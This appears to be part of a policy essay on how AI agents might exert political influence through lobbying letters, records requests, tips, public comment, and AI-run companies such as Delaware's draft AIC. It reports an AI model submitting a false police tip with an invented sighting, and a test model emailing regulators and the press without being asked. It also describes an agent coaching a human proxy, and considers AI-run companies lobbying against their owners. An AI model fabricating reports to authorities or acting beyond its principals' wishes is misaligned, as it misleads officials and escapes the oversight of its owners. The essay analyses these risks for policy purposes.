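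Kreps and Kriner advised legislative staff to check letters for details about the district, and pointed to software that could detect machine-written text with close to 90% accuracy. Neither is a reliable defence now. An AI agent can find local details, such as which factory closed last year, in seconds. And if a detector wrongly flags one human letter in ten, an office that receives a thousand human-written letters will treat a hundred of them as fakes. Many real constituents also use AI to write, and their letters deserve to count. It is more useful to know whether the sender lives in the district and meant to send the letter. Phoning a small sample of senders would often settle that, as it began to do in Los Angeles.

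Kreps and Kriner also suggest that legislators should rely more on polls and town meetings, much as the Brennan Center advises agencies to do. But if legislators' offices stop paying attention to their mail, they will probably listen more to people they already know, which will make a human lobbyist's access more useful than before.

### Small changes in many bills

In *AI and Political Lobbying*, a January 2023 essay on Schneier on Security, security technologist Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders worry more about precise targeting than about floods of letters. They imagine a system that maps political networks to find legislators who have real sway over their leaders but attract few lobbyists, then writes a message to suit each one. A lobbying firm with such a system could try to place text in every bill moving through Congress. It could also work in all the states at once,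 which few firms attempt now because laws and procedures differ so much.

The two returned to the subject in an MIT Technology Review essay, excerpted by the research blog beSpacific, about microlegislation, or small changes to the law that serve a narrow interest and that few people notice. They introduce it with a Massachusetts bill. In 2013 a legislator proposed restricting the commercial use of data from schoolchildren's online services, and privacy-minded teachers' advocates liked the idea. According to the essay, Microsoft's lobbyists were behind the bill and wanted to keep Google Docs out of classrooms. This was a whole bill rather than a clause in a larger one, but it would have worked in the same way, because people supported it for good reasons without knowing it was aimed at Google.

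AI makes such text easier to write but does less to help lobbyists get it introduced. Only a legislator can introduce a bill or offer an amendment, so each small change needs a sponsor, and the sponsor's staff will want to know who is asking. A lobbyist can ask a friendly office for only a few favours a year, so a firm that could write a clause for every bill would still not have enough sponsors. Congress also enacts only a few of every hundred bills, and lobbyists already compete for space in those. The argument that AI could increase lobbyists' influence is stronger for state legislatures, where many members work part-time with little staff and have long introduced text that interest groups wrote for them.

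The other limit on microlegislation is attention, since it works when nobody who would object reads it in time. AI helps both sides here. Google could have an AI system check every education bill in fifty states for wording that would shut out its products. Such checks protect large companies from one another, but they do less for people who would each lose a few cents from an obscure tax clause, since none of them has a reason to pay for the search. A newspaper or watchdog group could search for them at far lower cost than before, which may be the best use of AI in this area. But when leaders release a thousand-page bill the night before a vote, there may not be enough time to remove a clause even after someone finds it.

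So AI will probably do more to win small favours for interests that already have access than to help newcomers gain it. Schneier and Sanders largely agree. They hope that cheap software could give ordinary people some of a lobbyist's power, but they expect the biggest institutions to gain most, because lobbying still requires insiders who can meet legislators in person and money that people must supply. By their account, nearly 90% of federal lobbying already serves corporate interests.

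The lobbyist may also miss a small change. Suppose that Dunmore's AI system, while drafting the exemption for small shops, added a definition that also spared scheduling software from a government audit. The finance director checks that the exemption is there and sends the text to an aide who trusts her. The AI system doesn't need its own relationship with the aide because it can use hers. It might have added the definition to serve its own aim, or only because many of the bills it learned from contained similar ones.

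### What an exclusion changes

A law against AI personhood would have very little effect on lobbying or letters to legislators. An AI system can't register as a federal lobbyist, with or without such a law, because it isn't an individual. But registration imposes reporting duties rather than granting permission to lobby. Someone who doesn't meet the Lobbying Disclosure Act's definition of a lobbyist may still write to Congress, and has nothing to report.

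Excluding AI systems from the legal definition of "person" could even reduce what the public learns about lobbying. If a state's lobbying law puts its duties on any "person" who lobbies for pay, a definition like Tennessee's would exempt AI systems from those duties. A court might hold the company behind the system responsible instead, but only if the statute's wording allows it. In Brussels, where some access depends on registration, an AI system that couldn't register would lose access to a Commissioner's office, but Dunmore would register in its own name and send the finance director.

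Nay asked where to draw the line between human and AI influence on policy, and how lobbying disclosure should change to reflect it. The disclosure forms in Washington and Brussels still don't distinguish between the two. Lowering the American financial threshold and dropping the 20% test would bring more companies onto the register, but their reports would list the people who made the calls and a rounded sum. They wouldn't show whether an AI system had chosen which members to call, written the amendment or suggested what to say.

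## Records requests, complaints and public meetings

Someone who requests a public record or reports a crime usually doesn't have to show anything, whereas a plaintiff has to show an injury and a lobbyist who works enough hours has to register. An AI agent can therefore make a request or report today without putting a human's name on the form. Public meetings are harder for software, mainly because speakers have traditionally had to attend in person.

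### What records are good for

Under the federal Freedom of Information Act, "any person" can request records, whatever their motive. An old EPA web page told citizens that they didn't have to identify themselves or explain why they wanted a document. An agency still needs somewhere to send its answer, and it can charge commercial requesters more. The Act makes one exception, which bars intelligence agencies from granting requests from foreign governments or their representatives. This is hard to enforce against representatives who don't admit their role, and a rule against AI agents would be hard to enforce for the same reason.

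Suppose Dunmore, the hardware chain that opposed the bill on workers' schedules, wants to know how far a federal agency has got with a similar rule. Its AI agent files a records request for the calendars of the officials in charge, their emails with unions and retailers, and the contract with the economists who are estimating the costs. The calendars show whom the officials meet. The emails show who answers questions and who makes decisions, and the contract's delivery date suggests when the next version of the rule is due. The agency can usually withhold drafts of the rule, because an exemption protects its internal deliberations, but Dunmore still learns which official to approach and roughly when.

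A well-connected lobbyist learns much of this by talking to people. Records can't replace those conversations everywhere, because the Freedom of Information Act applies only to agencies, and the U.S. Code's definition of an agency excludes Congress and the courts.

Requesting records was always easy, but somebody then had to go through four thousand pages of emails to find the three that mattered. AI removes most of that work, and several companies already sell the result. Government Technology describes how NationGraph and its competitors mine minutes, agendas, budgets and strategy documents to help suppliers plan their pitches to governments. The same documents would be useful to anyone who wants to change what a government does.

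### What volume does to a small office

As town clerk of Panton, Vermont, which has 660 residents, Kyle Rowe handled budgets, vendor payments, tax disputes and records requests. One data company, SmartProcure, used to send a request about once a year, then began sending one every quarter. Other companies then started sending more specific requests every month or more often. Rowe said that answering them felt like doing unpaid opposition research on taxpayers' time, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Is Flooding Public Records Offices With Requests* (2026).

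SmartProcure and a competitor, Pursuit, each send roughly 180,000 records requests a year. NationGraph claims to send about 10,000 a day. If that is true, it sends more requests in a year than all federal agencies combined received in 2025, a record 1.7 million.

Individuals are also using AI to write requests. David Cuillier, a researcher at the University of Florida, concluded that at least 29% of the requests the Department of Education received in July 2026 were at least partly written by AI, up from almost none before 2025. Ann Arbor, Michigan, received 581 requests in 2021 and 937 in 2025. Requests to Chautauqua County, New York, doubled, and the county decided to hire another paralegal at a cost of $105,982. The county blamed AI programs for the increase, according to Observer Today's *County says AI creating overload of FOIL requests* (2026).

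These figures don't separate the two causes, and the difference matters for any remedy. A data company doesn't need AI to write its bulk requests, since it can send the same template to every town in the country. AI made the records more valuable, so investors paid for more requests. A resident using a chatbot presumably sends a single request that is longer and more confusing.

Some of these disputes may also be ending up in court. A Virginia official told a state advisory council in July 2026 that lawsuits to force the release of records had been almost unknown until AI tools became widely available, according to All Virginia News' *Virginia Reports Spike in FOIA Mandamus Cases Linked to AI Requests* (2026). She was speaking from memory, without a count, and corrected herself during the meeting to add one earlier case. Her account fits the national rise in lawsuits by people without lawyers.

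When a clerk spends a day on a data company's records request, a resident who wants to know why her property tax went up has to wait. Such delays can be accidental or deliberate. Before the 2022 midterms, people who believed that the 2020 election had been stolen sent local election offices waves of near-identical requests just as staff were preparing ballots. An AI agent could do the same to slow down a small regulator, using requests that were all different and all valid, and it would be difficult to prove that they came from one source.

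### Checking for a human in Illinois

Illinois has tried to deal with this by letting offices ask whether a requester is human. The rule is part of Public Act 104-0438, which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Illinois Lawyer Now's *Governor Signs Bill Amending OMA and FOIA* (2025). *Changes to FOIA and OMA Taking Effect on January 1, 2026* (2025), a notice to public bodies, cites mass-generated requests and cybersecurity as the reasons.

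An office that reasonably believes a request did not come from a person may ask the requester to confirm orally or in writing that they are a person, as Illinois Lawyer Now explained while the bill awaited signature. According to Franczek's *New Changes to Public Transparency Laws Set to Take Effect*, the office has five business days to ask, and its own deadline then stops running until the requester confirms. After 30 days without confirmation, the office may deny the request. It may not demand any personal, private or identifying information as proof.

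The proof can be a single sentence, which an AI agent could write, although a well-trained model ought to refuse to say that it is human. The rule will work best against bulk senders who never read the replies. A data company can presumably get past it by having one employee answer the emails. A resident whose spam filter catches the question may lose her request after a month without knowing why.

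Illinois General Assembly's *HB2792* (2025), one of two other bills introduced in the state that year, would have required every electronic system for requests to use a CAPTCHA like the one on Regulations.gov. The test requires no judgement from the clerk, but current AI agents can often pass such tests, and people could avoid it by emailing their requests.

The other bill would have created a category of "automated request", which the Illinois General Assembly's synopsis (2025) defines as a request that an office reasonably believes was drafted with AI assistance, or that was sent without any specific action by a human. If the hardware shop owner had her AI system draft a request, then read it and sent it herself, it would fall into the same category as requests that a bot mails to ten thousand towns. She could dispute the label, but she would lose because she did use AI. The enacted rule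 is better on this point because it depends on who submitted the request, so she can answer truthfully and get her records.

In *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Britain's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, also tells public bodies that they must answer AI-generated requests that meet the ordinary requirements. Officials had complained that such requests were long, repetitive and unclear. Some cite legal decisions that don't exist, but that doesn't make them invalid.

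The ordinary British requirements include giving the applicant's real name, and the ICO points to the rules on this requirement for bots that send requests with no human involvement. An agent acting for nobody would have no applicant to name. American federal law has no equivalent requirement, though an agency could probably refuse a request from an agent that said it was software.

A personhood exclusion would make that refusal safer and change little else. It wouldn't exclude any of SmartProcure's 180,000 requests, because they come from a company, which is a legal person. Rules about volume and purpose seem more promising. Illinois already gives offices more time to answer commercial requests and requests from people who send many, whether a person or software sends them. Higher fees for bulk commercial requests would also help Panton, without requiring residents to prove anything.

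### Complaints and tips

Agencies with few inspectors depend on outsiders to tell them where to look. A complaint about a restaurant or a drug trial can start an investigation, though the agency is usually free to ignore it and courts rarely question that choice. Most agencies accept anonymous reports, because people who fear their employer or a violent neighbour wouldn't otherwise come forward. Rewards are more restricted. The Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, pays a share of large penalties only to whistleblowers who are individuals.

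On 18 July 2026, the AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved killing. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model had to make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page described the killing and had a tip form. The model wrote that it might have information and added, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", although the website contained no description of a culprit. It asked the police to get in touch but left the name and contact fields empty, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

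Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it hadn't prohibited submitting forms in general. The company noticed the tip on 28 September, more than ten weeks after the model submitted it, and told the police in October. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found the tip in the site's records, where it had been labelled "spam" and had not been passed on.

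This is poor evidence that AI systems seek influence. Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content for its task and wasn't trying to mislead anyone for a purpose, though it says its view may change. The empty contact fields support that reading, since a model that wanted the police to act on its story would have given them a way to follow up. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) classes the case among sensitive forms that Claude submitted when it shouldn't have. Some cases in the report involved federal, state and local government websites.

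The incident is much better evidence about the channel. The form accepted a witness statement from an AI system that had not witnessed anything, and the department learned the source only because the developer disclosed it. A law against AI personhood would not have stopped the submission. It would not have helped a prosecutor either, because by Anthropic's account nobody at the company knew about the tip for ten weeks.

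Anthropic's earlier tests of Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, come closer to deliberate influence. In one simulation, reproduced in Anthropic's assessment of the model, Opus 4 worked as an information assistant at an invented drug company. Its instructions told it to "act boldly in service of your values" and to follow its conscience even against routine procedures. While looking into a simulated user's simple question, which was only loosely related to any wrongdoing, the model found plans to hide 55 serious adverse events in a clinical trial and destroy the original data.

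The model then emailed the Food and Drug Administration and the health department's inspector general before the user could step in. It copied the message to the Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower address and to ProPublica, a news organisation. It listed the evidence, asked for immediate intervention, offered testimony and signed the email "AI Assistant, Clinical Data Analyst".

Anthropic found that Opus 4 frequently took very bold action of this kind when its users were doing something egregiously wrong, it had access to a command line, and its instructions included something like "take initiative". Subtler instructions produced similar but somewhat milder behaviour. The company also had AI auditors put each of three models through 414 simulated conversations, and used a classifier to find surprising, high-impact actions that nobody had directly prompted. There were 58 for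 Opus 4, 45 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 36 for Claude Sonnet 4. These figures aren't rates for ordinary use, because the auditors were trying to provoke bad behaviour. The category also covers much more than reports to the authorities.

Opus 4 tried to get a government to act, though nobody had asked it to contact one. But its instructions had invited it to act on its conscience, and the designers had made the fraud extremely blatant. Many people would also want a human employee to warn a drug regulator about hidden deaths. None of this suggests that Opus 4 had a lasting political aim.

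A report from an AI agent would look the same to a regulator whether its evidence was right or wrong. Anthropic warns that such reports could be wrong when an agent sees only part of the evidence. For example, an assistant that finds a memo about "removing" trial data might not know that the company had already sent the full set to the regulator. An agent with an aim of its own could also send a well-organised file. Regulators will have to check the evidence, as they already do with anonymous tips, but false files that look professional will take longer to reject.

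An AI system could also persuade an employee to make the report. In July 2026, Anthropic published case studies of simulated agents, including one that coached a human proxy. Such a tip would come from a real witness with a name and phone number, so it would get more attention than the one in Philadelphia.

### Who gets to speak at a meeting

Nobody has a general right to address Congress, whose committees choose their own witnesses. City councils are more open. In San Diego, speakers fill in a slip at the entrance and get one minute per item, up to three minutes, according to the transcript in Red Tape Recordings' *City Council Meetings* (2026). In Mountain View, near San Francisco, they get up to three minutes on subjects that aren't on the agenda. State law forbids the council to act on those subjects, as the chair says in Red Tape Recordings' *City Council on 2026-08-25 5:00 PM* (2026),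 so speakers can't get a decision on them that evening.

Speaking time at a public hearing is limited even when a council allows a lot of it. The New York City Council's October 2026 hearing on the risks of AI lasted a little over ten hours, and 106 people spoke, according to BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts*. That averages less than six minutes each, including officials and council members. A council can't listen to ten thousand people, though its staff can use software to sort that many written comments overnight.

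Suppose Dunmore wants thirty objections to a city ordinance on shop hours. If the council accepted written statements from any legal person, Dunmore could set up thirty subsidiaries and have its AI system write a different statement for each. Every subsidiary would pass a personhood test. If the council instead required speakers to attend in person, Dunmore would need to find thirty people willing to give up an evening, and find them again for the next meeting. Requiring presence is therefore a stronger filter than requiring personhood, because a company can easily create legal persons and copy software, but a human can be in only one place at a time.

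Requiring people to attend in person limits how many can speak, but it doesn't control who writes their words. A resident who waits three hours and then reads out a minute of AI-written text has met the requirement. Councillors will assume that she holds the view she reads out, and they may be right, since she cared enough to wait.

AI systems have occasionally appeared at hearings themselves. In October 2022, Ai-Da, a robot that makes paintings, appeared before a House of Lords committee that had invited it and its maker, Aidan Meller. The robot answered questions the committee had supplied in advance. The chair said that it was not a witness in its own right and that Meller was responsible for what it said. Whoever runs a hearing can usually turn away a visible machine, as the New York appeals judges did with the litigant's avatar, and doesn't need a personhood statute to do so.

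It is harder to tell whether a speaker is human over the phone. A new California law requires cities to let people comment remotely at council meetings (Replogle, *This new California law*, 2026). Inglewood now takes comments by phone and Zoom (LAist, *Can’t make it to an Inglewood City Council meeting?*, 2026). In Long Beach, people had sometimes waited through hours of a meeting to speak (Donegan, *Want to speak your mind?*, 2026). The law will help people who work evenings, look after children or can't easily travel, who are probably the residents councils hear from least.

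Remote access also removes most of the limits that in-person attendance placed on who could comment. Software can produce a convincing voice, wait on hold indefinitely and take part in every council meeting in the state on the same night. Five hundred callers with one minute each would take more than eight hours. Human callers have already disrupted California meetings in a cruder way. In 2023, people phoned in racist and antisemitic abuse to several councils, and San Francisco's Board of Supervisors responded by ending most remote comment. Cities that are now required to offer remote access can't simply end it in response to abuse.

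San Diego limits the damage somewhat by hearing the people in the room first. It accepts no more in-person speakers once remote testimony begins. A long queue of callers can therefore delay the vote but can't take the place of residents who came in person. A council could also cap the total time for remote speakers and draw names by lot when too many call. An organiser with five hundred synthetic voices would still win most of the draws unless the city also checked that each caller was a different human being.

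## Companies run by AI agents

Most channels are as open to companies as to people, and officials rarely ask who runs a company. An AI agent that manages a company can therefore send comments, letters and records requests in the name of the company, which is a legal person even though the agent isn't. An AI agent called Luna already chooses the stock, sets prices and hires staff at Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that opened as an experiment in April 2026, according to *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026).

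Company law still requires humans in certain posts. The directors of a Delaware corporation, for example, must be natural persons. Lawyers have looked for ways around such rules for more than a decade, and Delaware officials have now drafted a law that would make an AI agent the official manager of a company.

### Companies with no human members

The law professor Shawn Bayern worked out the best-known method for putting a program in control of a company. Someone sets up a limited liability company (LLC), whose owners are called members, signs an operating agreement that commits the company to follow a program's output, and then resigns. If state law lets the company survive without members, the program controls a legal person that can own property and sue. Many states dissolve an LLC that goes without members for too long, so in one variant two companies own each other.

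Another law professor, Lynn LoPucki, argued in 2018 that such companies would mostly be useful for crime and that states should ban them (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026, *How to Count AIs*). Wyoming and Tennessee instead recognise decentralised autonomous organisations, which people set up on a blockchain and whose decisions can run through an algorithm. Tennessee therefore lets an organisation governed by software register as a legal entity, while its new definition of "person" excludes software. The two laws don't conflict, because the legal person is the organisation. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has proposed a company with no human owner or director, according to Mentat's *The human-optional corporation*.

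### Delaware's draft, clause by clause

Delaware matters more than most places because over two million companies have their legal home there. Their taxes and fees bring in about a third of the state's revenue. The Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025) set up a subcommittee to plan a trial of AI agents in corporate governance after the legislature passed a joint resolution on the subject. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, told the commission that the "human touches" in the existing rules would probably prevent an AI agent from starting an LLC, Government Technology reported.

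*An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware General Assembly, 2026), a draft bill dated 2 June, would create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC) and a regulatory sandbox. The sandbox would be a supervised trial in which the state could exempt approved participants from some of its rules.

Suppose that Dunmore, the hardware chain, is a Delaware company and sets up an AIC to sell shift-planning software to other shops.

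**The owner.** An AIC has exactly one owner, called the member, which can be a human or a Delaware corporation, limited partnership, statutory trust or LLC. During the trial only organisations can apply, so Dunmore qualifies but its founder would have to form a company first. An AIC can't be the member of another AIC, but the draft doesn't stop it from owning an ordinary LLC that owns a second AIC. If the second AIC bought the company that owns the first, no human would own any of them, as with the two LLCs that own each other. The committee that admits participants could refuse such an arrangement. Each member must name a human representative, but that person needn't own anything.

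Dunmore designates an AI agent as manager, and the agent can then bind the company as a human manager would. Section 81-102 defines "person" to include an AI agent "when used with respect to the manager". This very limited personhood gives the agent a job and some duties but no property. Under the draft, the agent is also presumed to have intended the foreseeable results of its acts, and the AIC is presumed to know whatever the agent knows. If a court applied these presumptions outside company law, they could help a prosecutor charge the AIC with knowingly sending an agency a false complaint.

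Under section 81-203, an AIC may have any lawful purpose except banking and needn't seek a profit. Its public certificate must describe the purpose in reasonable detail. Section 81-204 lets it sue and be sued in its own name and do whatever is "necessary or convenient" to carry on its activities within that purpose.

If the AIC's software wipes a customer's payroll records and causes a $2 million loss, the AIC must pay. Under section 81-303, Dunmore normally doesn't have to, as long as the AIC was adequately capitalised at the time. This means, among other things, that the AIC could pay its debts and held a minimum amount of cash set by the Secretary of State. Dunmore loses the protection if it used the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of the law, or if it let the AIC do business outside its stated purpose when it knew or should have known.

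Jenkins (2026) notes in *Alternative Entities* that the law professor Andrew Baker thinks this shield is too generous, while Ann Lipton, also a law professor, questions whether it would work as intended. Both could be right. The draft removes the usual argument that an owner is responsible for an agent acting on its behalf, but it leaves Dunmore liable for its own conduct, so a customer could still claim that Dunmore was careless in choosing the agent.

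### Who decides to sue

Patibanda-Sanchez and John Nay, whose company Norm Ai leads the state's partnership with industry on AICs, presented the plan in July. They wrote that an AIC can sue and be sued "at the agent's direction" (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*). The draft's main author, corporate lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, likewise told Spotlight Delaware (2026) that AI agents could file and defend lawsuits.

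Section 81-702 of the draft is hard to reconcile with this, because only the member "may initiate and maintain" a lawsuit in the AIC's name to enforce the AIC's rights. The agent could presumably run the defence if somebody sued the AIC. It could also find a grievance, draft the complaint and recommend filing it, but Dunmore would have to bring the case. Perhaps the sponsors think that an owner who approves whatever the agent recommends is suing at the agent's direction. If so, Dunmore would be acting as the agent's proxy, and the clause would provide little protection.

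Without Section 81-702, an AIC could normally meet the capacity and standing requirements that prevent an AI agent from suing in its own name. The section is the only clause that reserves a political channel for the owner, though its drafters were probably thinking about ordinary commercial disputes.

### What the AIC could do in politics

Neither the sandbox chapter nor the company chapter mentions lobbying or elections, so the AIC could lobby for a rule that Dunmore opposes. Suppose Dunmore opposes the proposed federal rule on workers' schedules, but the AIC sells shift-planning software and would benefit greatly from it. The AIC's agent, whose goal is to raise sales, files a comment supporting the rule and emails every member of the relevant subcommittee. The agency must give the comment the same response as any other company's, although nobody at Dunmore chose to support the rule and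 the staff there may not notice that the agent did.

The emails wouldn't put the AIC on the federal lobbying register either, if it has no human employee who could count as a lobbyist.

Some of the sandbox rules might restrain the agent indirectly:

- A participant may test its product only with a "counterparty", meaning an organisation that does business with the AIC. Someone could read this as a ban on lobbying, because a senator isn't a customer. The more natural reading is that it limits only the product test, since no company can operate without writing to outsiders such as tax offices.
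- The committee that approves applications can attach conditions, so it could forbid political activity case by case.
- The Secretary of State can suspend a participant and order its AIC dissolved for acting outside its approved application, or for anything "contrary to public policy or harmful to the interests of this State".

The last power is broad enough to stop almost any campaign, but an official could abuse it by suspending an AIC that lobbied against the official's own policies. Under the draft, the participant could appeal only to the committee that the same official chairs. A federal judge might still hear a claim that the suspension violated the right to free speech.

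Other clauses could weaken oversight. Applicants can ask the committee to waive state rules, and the draft bars waivers of criminal and consumer law but not of lobbying disclosure. An agency that regulates the business can veto a waiver of its own rules. The AIC must tell customers that it is a temporary test that the state doesn't endorse, but it needn't tell legislators. The agent must record every action, and the Secretary of State can inspect those records. However, records that participants submit to the state are exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law, so a journalist couldn't use a records request to learn what the agent had told the legislature.

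Dunmore has better tools than the state does. It can forbid political activity in the AIC's operating agreement, replace the agent, or dissolve the company at any time. These tools only help if the owner pays attention, and the appeal of an AIC is that the owner doesn't have to. The draft also makes Dunmore owe the AIC duties of loyalty and care, which might discourage it from stopping the AIC's political activity for Dunmore's own benefit. But normally only Dunmore could sue on the AIC's behalf, so it faces little risk of being sued for breaching those duties.

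### The politics of the bill

Nobody had introduced the bill by 19 November 2026, when Quinn described it as still a draft. Spotlight Delaware expects it to reach the legislature in 2027. It would need a three-fifths vote in each chamber because it imposes a tax of $1,000 a year for each AIC. The sandbox would run for 30 months, and the Act would expire after 36 months unless legislators extended it.

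Supporters argue that AI agents already do business and that a legal form would at least make them traceable. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the subcommittee, said Morgan Stanley was giving AI agents access to its trading platforms. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez warn that a ban would push companies run by AI agents offshore. Revenue is also a motive. Patibanda-Sanchez told the commission that a new type of company would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues". Her office would help decide which companies to admit.

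On 26 October James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor asking for documents on safety assessments and the industry's part in the plan. He objected that the AIC could protect owners and investors from liability for harmful acts and warned that the inquiry could lead to federal limits on state AI initiatives, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

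The public argument has been almost entirely about who pays for accidents. This is a little surprising, because Nay himself asked in a 2023 paper on AI lobbyists where to draw the line between human and AI influence, a line the AIC draft doesn't draw.

### A-corps

Arbel and colleagues also want a company form for AI agents, but because nobody can tell the agents apart. An agent can copy itself many times, pass work to models from other developers and delete the copies the same day. If one of them breaks into someone else's network, a court has no obvious defendant.

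The proposed remedy is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which humans would own and AI systems would run. The owners would have to disclose their ownership. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Its official acts would need a digital certificate to have legal effect, and any act with one would count as the A-corp's, whichever copy of the AI performed it. The managing agent could also issue narrower permissions, such as authority to spend up to $100, which a seller could check in a public registry in a fraction of a second.

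The A-corp has to connect each act to a human owner, which the certificate and registry would do. It also has to find an AI actor with goals stable enough for the law to influence, so that it obeys the law even when no human is watching. Arbel and colleagues expect financial pressure to solve this second problem. AI agents need computing power and other resources, so those in charge of an A-corp would guard its assets and share control only with systems that have the same goals. A-corps that chose badly would go broke, and the survivors would avoid breaking the law because paying damages would drain their resources.

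The proposal for identifying owners is much more convincing than the theory about incentives. Web browsers already check billions of certificates, so the technology is familiar. But bankruptcy weeds out badly run companies slowly, and they could do a good deal of harm first. The paper also acknowledges that an owner could take all of an A-corp's money as dividends, which would leave its AI managers little reason to protect the company.

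The certificate may be the most useful part for political channels. If every email from an AI agent carried one, a senator's aide could see which company sent it, though she wouldn't usually learn who owned the company. Voluntary adoption wouldn't achieve this, because an agent could stay anonymous by leaving the certificate out. Arbel and colleagues therefore think the law should eventually require agents that deal with the public to act through A-corps.

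### The cost of splitting

Both the A-corp and the AIC limit what the owner can lose. The economist Claudio Zucca objects that AI makes this protection far too easy to multiply (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, 2026).

Suppose a business has $1 million in assets and causes $5 million of harm. It pays $1 million and the victims bear the rest. If the owner had instead divided the business among ten AI-run companies with $100,000 each, only the company that caused the harm would have to pay. The victims would get $100,000 and the owner would keep $900,000. Owners of ordinary companies can do this too, but every extra company needs managers, who cost almost nothing if they are AI agents.

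Zucca adds that many of these companies would run on the same model, so one defect could make them all fail at once. An insurer can't spread that risk, and the model's developer, who is best placed to prevent the defect, pays only a small share of the damage under current law. Zucca would treat companies under common control as a single company for liability, and would make developers pay for defects in their models and hold capital to cover those payments.

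The criticism fits Delaware's draft well, because its capital test applies to each AIC separately. The sandbox makes splitting harder for now, since each product needs its own application and the committee can reject it. If Delaware later made AICs generally available, as Patibanda-Sanchez hopes, a tax of $1,000 a year would discourage few owners from splitting.

Splitting would also be politically useful, since a hundred AICs running on one model could write to a city council under a hundred names, much as Dunmore could with thirty subsidiaries.

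Arbel and colleagues consider whether A-corps would hasten gradual disempowerment. They reply that the profits of automation will go somewhere in any case, that governments can tax A-corps and redistribute the money, and that people will still vote and regulate. The economic reasoning is sound, but it assumes that A-corps won't sway those political decisions. A rich A-corp would have good reason to oppose a new tax, and whether it could spend money doing so depends on which rights the Constitution guarantees to companies.

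### Election money

In *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010), a non-profit company wanted to distribute a film attacking Hillary Clinton during the 2008 primaries. The Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that the government may not ban companies from spending their own money on election speech, provided they act independently of candidates. The Court left in place the ban on corporate donations to federal candidates and the rules on disclosure. Later that year, an appeals court let donors give unlimited sums to groups that only spend independently, now known as super PACs.

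An AIC would probably start with the same rights, which is the shortcut Hoel feared. It could buy advertisements against a candidate or pay a super PAC to do so. It is less clear whether it could give directly to candidates, because the Federal Election Commission would have to decide how to classify it. The commission treats some LLCs as corporations and attributes gifts from others to their owners, depending largely on how the LLCs are taxed.

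The majority in *Citizens United* gave two kinds of reasons, which lead to different answers about AI. One kind concerns speakers. Companies are "associations of citizens", and people don't lose their freedom of speech by joining together. On this view, an AIC's advertisement is protected because Dunmore's owners are speaking through it. This reasoning seems strained if the owners never saw the advertisement, and it fails for a circle of companies with no human owner.

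The rest of the reasoning concerns listeners. Voters are entitled to hear arguments and judge them, and an argument can inform them no matter who makes it. Justice Scalia, who agreed with the majority, wrote that the First Amendment covers "speech, not speakers". This reasoning doesn't depend on a human being behind the message, so it could protect the speech of a company that nobody owns.

However, the courts have accepted the listener argument only in part. In 2012 the Supreme Court upheld, without writing an opinion, the ban on election spending by most foreign nationals. The ban applies even though American voters might learn something from a Canadian's advertisement, because, the lower court had reasoned, a country may keep outsiders from taking part in its self-government. An AI agent is at least as much of an outsider as a Canadian. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against the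 chatbot company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida also declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

A flat ban on election spending by AI-run companies would still be legally risky, because most of them will have human owners with rights. A rule that a human must approve each election payment has a better chance of surviving a court challenge, because it doesn't stop anyone who wants to speak from doing so. Federal rules already bar foreign nationals from taking part in a company's decisions about election spending. Those rules don't cover an AI agent, even one trained by a foreign company, because they define a foreign national as an individual or an organisation.

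### Taking politics out of a company's powers

States have tried to get around *Citizens United*, so far with little success. Montana had banned corporate election spending since 1912, and its supreme court upheld the ban after *Citizens United*. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2012 without hearing argument. In 2023 Minnesota barred spending by companies with even modest foreign ownership, but a federal judge blocked the law before it took effect.

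A newer campaign in Montana relies on the fact that companies have only the powers a state gives them. Under its proposal, Montana would no longer give companies the power to spend money on politics, and the limit would also apply to companies from other states that operate in Montana. Supporters say this does not regulate speech, because a company has no right to do something it lacks the power to do. In January 2026 the Montana Supreme Court kept a first version off the ballot because it combined several constitutional changes in one vote, and the campaign redrafted it as an ordinary statute.

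The *Citizens United* majority rejected the argument that companies must give up political speech in return for advantages such as limited liability. The theory behind the Montana plan is clever, but judges may well see it as the same argument in different words.

Delaware would have a somewhat stronger position with AICs. No AIC exists yet, so none would lose a power it had used, and the draft already confines each one to its stated purpose. Legislators could add a sentence excluding lobbying and election spending from that purpose. Dunmore could still speak freely in its own name, which would make the limit easier to defend in court. The limit would also protect owners like Dunmore from an agent that campaigns against them.

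### A Delaware company in Utah

Utah forbids its courts, agencies and councils from recognising an AI system as a legal person. Suppose Utah's legislature is considering its own bill on work schedules, and Dunmore's AIC supports the bill.

The first question is whether Utah must treat the AIC as an AI system or as a company. American states have generally recognised one another's companies since the Supreme Court's decision in *Bank of Augusta v. Earle* (1839), though a state can limit what they do within its borders. The AIC is a separate entity from its manager, and Utah's exclusion doesn't cover companies. Utah also passed a law in 2023 that lets decentralised autonomous organisations become legal entities, so its legislators evidently accept some companies that software helps to govern.

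An opponent could argue that because Delaware's draft calls the agent a "person", Utah can't accept the agent's signature without recognising it as one. A judge would probably answer that the signature binds the company without giving the agent any rights. The argument would be stronger if someone asked a Utah court to enforce the agent's own duties under the operating agreement, because Utah's definition of personhood includes obligations. But a dispute over political activity seems unlikely to require enforcing those duties.

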